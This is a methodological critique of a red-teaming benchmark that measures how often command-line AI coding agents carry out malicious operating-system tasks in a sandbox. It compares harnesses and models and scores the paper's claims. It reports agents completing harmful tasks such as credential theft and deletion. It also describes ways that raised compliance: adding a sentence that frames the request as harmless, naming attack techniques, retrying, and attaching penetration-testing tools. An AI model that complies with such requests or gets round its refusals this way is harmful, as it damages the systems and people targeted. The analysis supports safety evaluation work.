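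Most of the difference between DeepSeek's results in ReAct and OpenClaw came from immediate refusals. It immediately refused 22 of the 26 tasks in ReAct but only three in OpenClaw. GPT-4o in OpenClaw, by contrast, got past an immediate refusal on 17 tasks but completed only two.

The experiment doesn't show which part of OpenClaw made DeepSeek more willing. The researchers supplied their own system prompt, so the result applies to OpenClaw with that prompt. A normal installation may behave differently.

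### Which comparisons separate the model from the harness

The 14 configurations allow some controlled comparisons, but several well-known products differ in both model and harness.

| Comparison | What changes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct and OpenClaw, with each of four models | Harness | Of 140: GPT-4o 58 and 41, DeepSeek 53 and 81, Kimi 44 and 68, GLM 56 and 59 |
| Cursor CLI and Cursor IDE, both with Claude Opus 4.1 | Harness | Of 140: 58 and 45 |
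| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 and with Opus 4.7 | Model | Of 140: 29 and 27 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro | Both | Of 140: 27 and 32 |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro and the OpenAI Agent SDK with GPT-5.4 | Both | Of 140: 32 each |

Readers can also use the first row to compare models within one harness, but the ranking depends on the harness. GPT-4o completed the most tasks of the four models in ReAct and the fewest in OpenClaw.

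The tie in the last row doesn't mean that GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are equally safe, because their harnesses also differ.

The two Cursor products differed mainly on the detailed requests, where the command-line version completed 46 of 74 and the editor version 29. Within five attempts, the command-line version completed 57 and the editor version 56. Choosing the editor for its lower score would therefore give very little protection from a user who tries again.

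Claude Code and both Cursor products ran the commands through an external tool that the researchers had connected. A product's restrictions on its own shell may not cover such a tool. Codex's restrictions, for example, don't. These rows are therefore poor evidence of how the same products behave when they run commands through their built-in shells.

### A better-informed or more persistent attacker

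The detailed requests succeeded more often than the direct ones in all 14 configurations. The average attack success rate was 46.14% for detailed requests and 24.46% for direct ones, and the average start rates were 71.53% and 44.46%. The researchers suggest that a named technique gives the agent a method to follow, and that each step looks like ordinary administration work.

That explanation is plausible, but the two sets of tasks differ in more than detail. The researchers expanded 40 goals into 74 variants, so a goal with several variants counts several times. In one published pair, the direct request is to delete a system folder on the workstation, while the detailed version sets up a delayed deletion on another machine. Isolating the effect of detail would require keeping the target and outcome the same and averaging the results across each goal's variants.

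The researchers then added one sentence that presented the request as something harmless, and tested it on eight configurations. The added sentence raised the attack success rate by an average of 10.81 percentage points on the detailed requests and 11.06 points on the multi-stage tasks.

The sentence's effect varied widely between the agents behind these averages. Claude Code with Opus 4.7 succeeded on 16 of the 74 detailed requests without the added sentence and 37 with it, a statistically significant increase (p < 0.01) however much the two sets of successes overlap. But GPT-4o in ReAct completed only two multi-stage tasks with the sentence, compared with six without it, and started three instead of 16. A company using some other agent can't assume that the sentence would raise its risk by 11 points, or at all.

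The third change was to allow five attempts, on a different set of eight configurations. Averaged over the three kinds of task, the share that succeeded at least once was 42.21%, which is 14.53 points above the same configurations' single-attempt rate. The 42.21% is not comparable with the 29.76% average for all 14 configurations, because the two figures cover different sets of agents. The paper calculates the increase correctly but describes it as covering "all evaluated model-framework combinations", when it covers only these eight.

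Retrying raised the attack success rate much more for some products than for others. On the detailed requests, five attempts raised the rate for Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 from 24% to 70%, close to the 75% expected if every task had the same independent chance of success on each attempt. The rate for Gemini CLI rose only from 39% to 45%, compared with 92% under the same assumption, because most tasks that failed once kept failing. Claude Code therefore looks clearly safer after one attempt, but Gemini CLI looks safer after five.

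### Added tools in one product

In a separate experiment, the researchers connected professional penetration-testing tools to Cursor IDE with Claude Sonnet 4. They ran the 26 multi-stage tasks with and without the tools. On the first attempt, the start rate was 80.77% higher with the tools, and the attack success rate was 53.85% higher. Within five attempts, the attack success rate was 38.46% higher.

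The researchers call these percentage increases, but they are almost certainly percentage points, because each corresponds to a whole number of tasks out of 26: 21 more started, 14 more completed on the first attempt and ten more completed within five attempts. If so, Cursor IDE started at most five of the tasks without the tools.

This contrast is well designed because the product and the model stay the same. It also suggests that the tools affected the agent's willingness as well as its ability. However, the result covers one toolkit and one older model, so we can't assume that every security tool a user connects would make a product this much more dangerous.

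### Why 30% is not a rate for command-line agents

The researchers report an average attack success rate of 29.76% across all agents and task types. Weighting the same results in other reasonable ways gives different averages.

| What counts equally | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Each of the three kinds of task (the researchers' figure) | 29.8% |
| Every trial | 34.8% |
| Each of the seven harnesses, over all 140 tasks | 31.6% |
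| Every trial, with only Claude Code, Gemini CLI and the two Cursor products | 27.3% |

The first figure gives the 26 multi-stage tasks as much weight as the 74 detailed requests. The first two also depend heavily on ReAct and OpenClaw, which account for eight of the 14 configurations because each ran with four models. Individual configurations ranged from 19.3% for Claude Code with Opus 4.7 to 57.9% for OpenClaw with DeepSeek.

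None of the averages estimates how often command-line agents in general would comply, because the tested configurations and tasks are not a random sample of the agents and requests in use. Testing OpenClaw with two more models would probably change the average even if no agent became safer or more dangerous. The average also isn't suitable for tracking progress between versions of the paper, because the revision replaced AutoGPT, one of the six agents listed in the earlier version, with OpenClaw and the OpenAI Agent SDK.

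### The abstract and the limitations

The earlier abstract of *Your Cursor is Not Secure*, in its listing for the machine learning conference ICML, describes "critical vulnerabilities in current frontier CLI agents" and calls for urgent research. The revised abstract is more carefully worded. It places the test in a "controlled multi-host sandbox" and concludes that agents can complete "a non-negligible fraction" of the malicious tasks. It also states that the checks are deterministic and that the measured effects are real changes to an operating system.

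The new wording still refers to "current CLI agents" as a group, without any rates or versions. Some of the tested software was already old. Cursor CLI's release number dates it to September 2025, and Claude Code was at version 2.0.35, well before the releases that changed its default permission mode and how it presents external tools.

In the limitations section, the researchers write that they put "controlled and reproducible evaluation over full enterprise fidelity". They say the sandbox leaves out Windows, cloud infrastructure, company login systems, intrusion detection software and each organisation's own access rules. A security team can compare this list with its own network. The researchers also acknowledge that building tasks by hand limits how many they can add. The section covers the environment well but doesn't address the choice of harnesses, the small number of multi-stage tasks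 or the use of single attempts.

Elsewhere, the researchers advise caution about two categories of attack because isolated successes dominate the averages for those categories. The same caution would suit their finding that credential theft had the highest success rate, 56.82%, because the individual percentages show that this figure is based on 11 tasks in eight configurations.

### A completed scope statement

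The experiment details give the machine and software versions but not the test dates or permission modes, which the researchers would have to add from their own records. A scope statement for AdvCLI, with those gaps marked, could read as follows.

| Field | Statement |
|---|---|
| Model and harness | GPT-4o, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GLM 5.1 in ReAct and in OpenClaw 2026.4.27; GPT-5.4 in OpenAI Agents SDK 0.17.0; Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.7 in Claude Code 2.0.35; Gemini 2.5 Pro in Gemini CLI 0.6.1; Claude Opus 4.1 in Cursor CLI 2025.09.18 and Cursor IDE 1.6.42. To add: exact model identifiers, and whether another model ever answered. |
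| Dates | To add: first and last trial for each configuration. |
| Settings and permissions | We supplied a system prompt for OpenClaw and the OpenAI SDK. Claude Code and both Cursor products ran commands through an external tool. To add: permission modes, approvals, and limits on steps and time. |
| Tasks | 140 malicious requests that three of our experts built from public attack techniques: 40 direct, 74 detailed and 26 multi-stage. We kept only those that a fixed script could check on Ubuntu 22.04. |
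| Environment | Three Linux containers on an isolated network, on one laptop, with synthetic credentials and some deliberately weak settings. |
| Attacker | The user, who asks openly for a harmful result. The detailed requests assume knowledge of attack techniques. The main results allow one attempt and no revision. |
| Trials and exclusions | One attempt at each task in each of 14 configurations, 1,960 in total. Separate tests on eight configurations each covered five attempts and one reframing. To add: crashes, timeouts and refusals by the provider's filters. |
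| Uncertainty | For a rate near 50%, the 95% Wilson margin is about 18 points on the multi-stage tasks, 15 on the direct ones and 11 on the detailed ones. Related tasks may make the true margins wider. |
| Varied and fixed | Four models ran in two harnesses, and Opus 4.1 ran in two Cursor products. Comparisons between vendors' own products change the model and the harness together. |
| Covered | Whether these configurations attempt and complete these tasks in this sandbox. The averages describe our test set. |
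| Not covered | Later models and releases, products running commands through their built-in shells, Windows and cloud systems, networks with intrusion detection, planted instructions, and users who revise a request after each refusal. |
| What would overturn it | We would withdraw a completed task if its check proved faulty. We would revise DeepSeek's 15 of 26 in OpenClaw if a repeat gave 7 or fewer, or 23 or more (exact test, 5% level). |

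### Which claims stand

| Claim | Verdict | Restatement or next step |
|---|---|---|
| Command-line agents can carry out malicious operating-system tasks | Stands | Each of the 14 configurations completed at least 27 of the 140 tasks in the sandbox. |
| The harness can change how often a model complies | Stands for one model | DeepSeek V4 Pro completed one multi-stage task in ReAct and 15 in OpenClaw. |
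| Attack knowledge makes requests more successful | Narrow | The 74 detailed tasks succeeded more often than the 40 direct ones, but the two sets don't match goal by goal. |
| A simple reframing substantially increases the risk | Narrow | The increase is clear for Claude Code with Opus 4.7 on detailed requests. Some configurations showed a decrease. |
| Testing one attempt underestimates the risk | Narrow | Five attempts added between 5 and 46 points on the detailed requests, depending on the configuration. |
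| Penetration-testing tools make attacks easier | Narrow | One toolkit had this effect in Cursor IDE with Claude Sonnet 4. |
| Filters that screen requests are insufficient | New experiment | Run both filters on the current tasks and on harmless requests. |
| Stronger future agents may increase the risk | New experiment | Run newer models in the same harnesses, with the same tasks. |
| Agents would do similar damage in a company network | New experiment | Add the missing systems and defences, then repeat the tasks. |

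The claim about filters needs a new experiment, partly because its numbers don't fit the current benchmark of 74 tasks. The researchers report that one filter let through 28.75% of the detailed requests and another let through 83.75%. Neither percentage is possible with 74 tasks, but they are exactly 23 and 67 out of 80, so the figures may come from an earlier set of tasks. The new experiment should include harmless requests, because otherwise a filter that blocks everything would get a perfect score.

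The researchers also conclude that current safety mechanisms don't reliably prevent harmful actions. The completed tasks support this for the tested configurations, but the results don't show which mechanisms were active or how much each one helped. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (2026) compares trials with one security mechanism switched on and off, keeping the task, attack and model the same. Most of its comparisons use ten trials per setting. The same design could show how many of Claude Code's refusals in AdvCLI came from the harness and how many from the model.

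The system prompt could also explain DeepSeek's results. To test this, the researchers could run the model in ReAct and OpenClaw, with and without their own system prompt. Ten trials of each of the 26 multi-stage tasks in all four combinations would take 1,040 trials, about half as many as the main experiment. If DeepSeek became equally willing to do the tasks in both harnesses once the prompts matched, the prompt would be the likely cause, and changing it would be much easier than replacing the harness.
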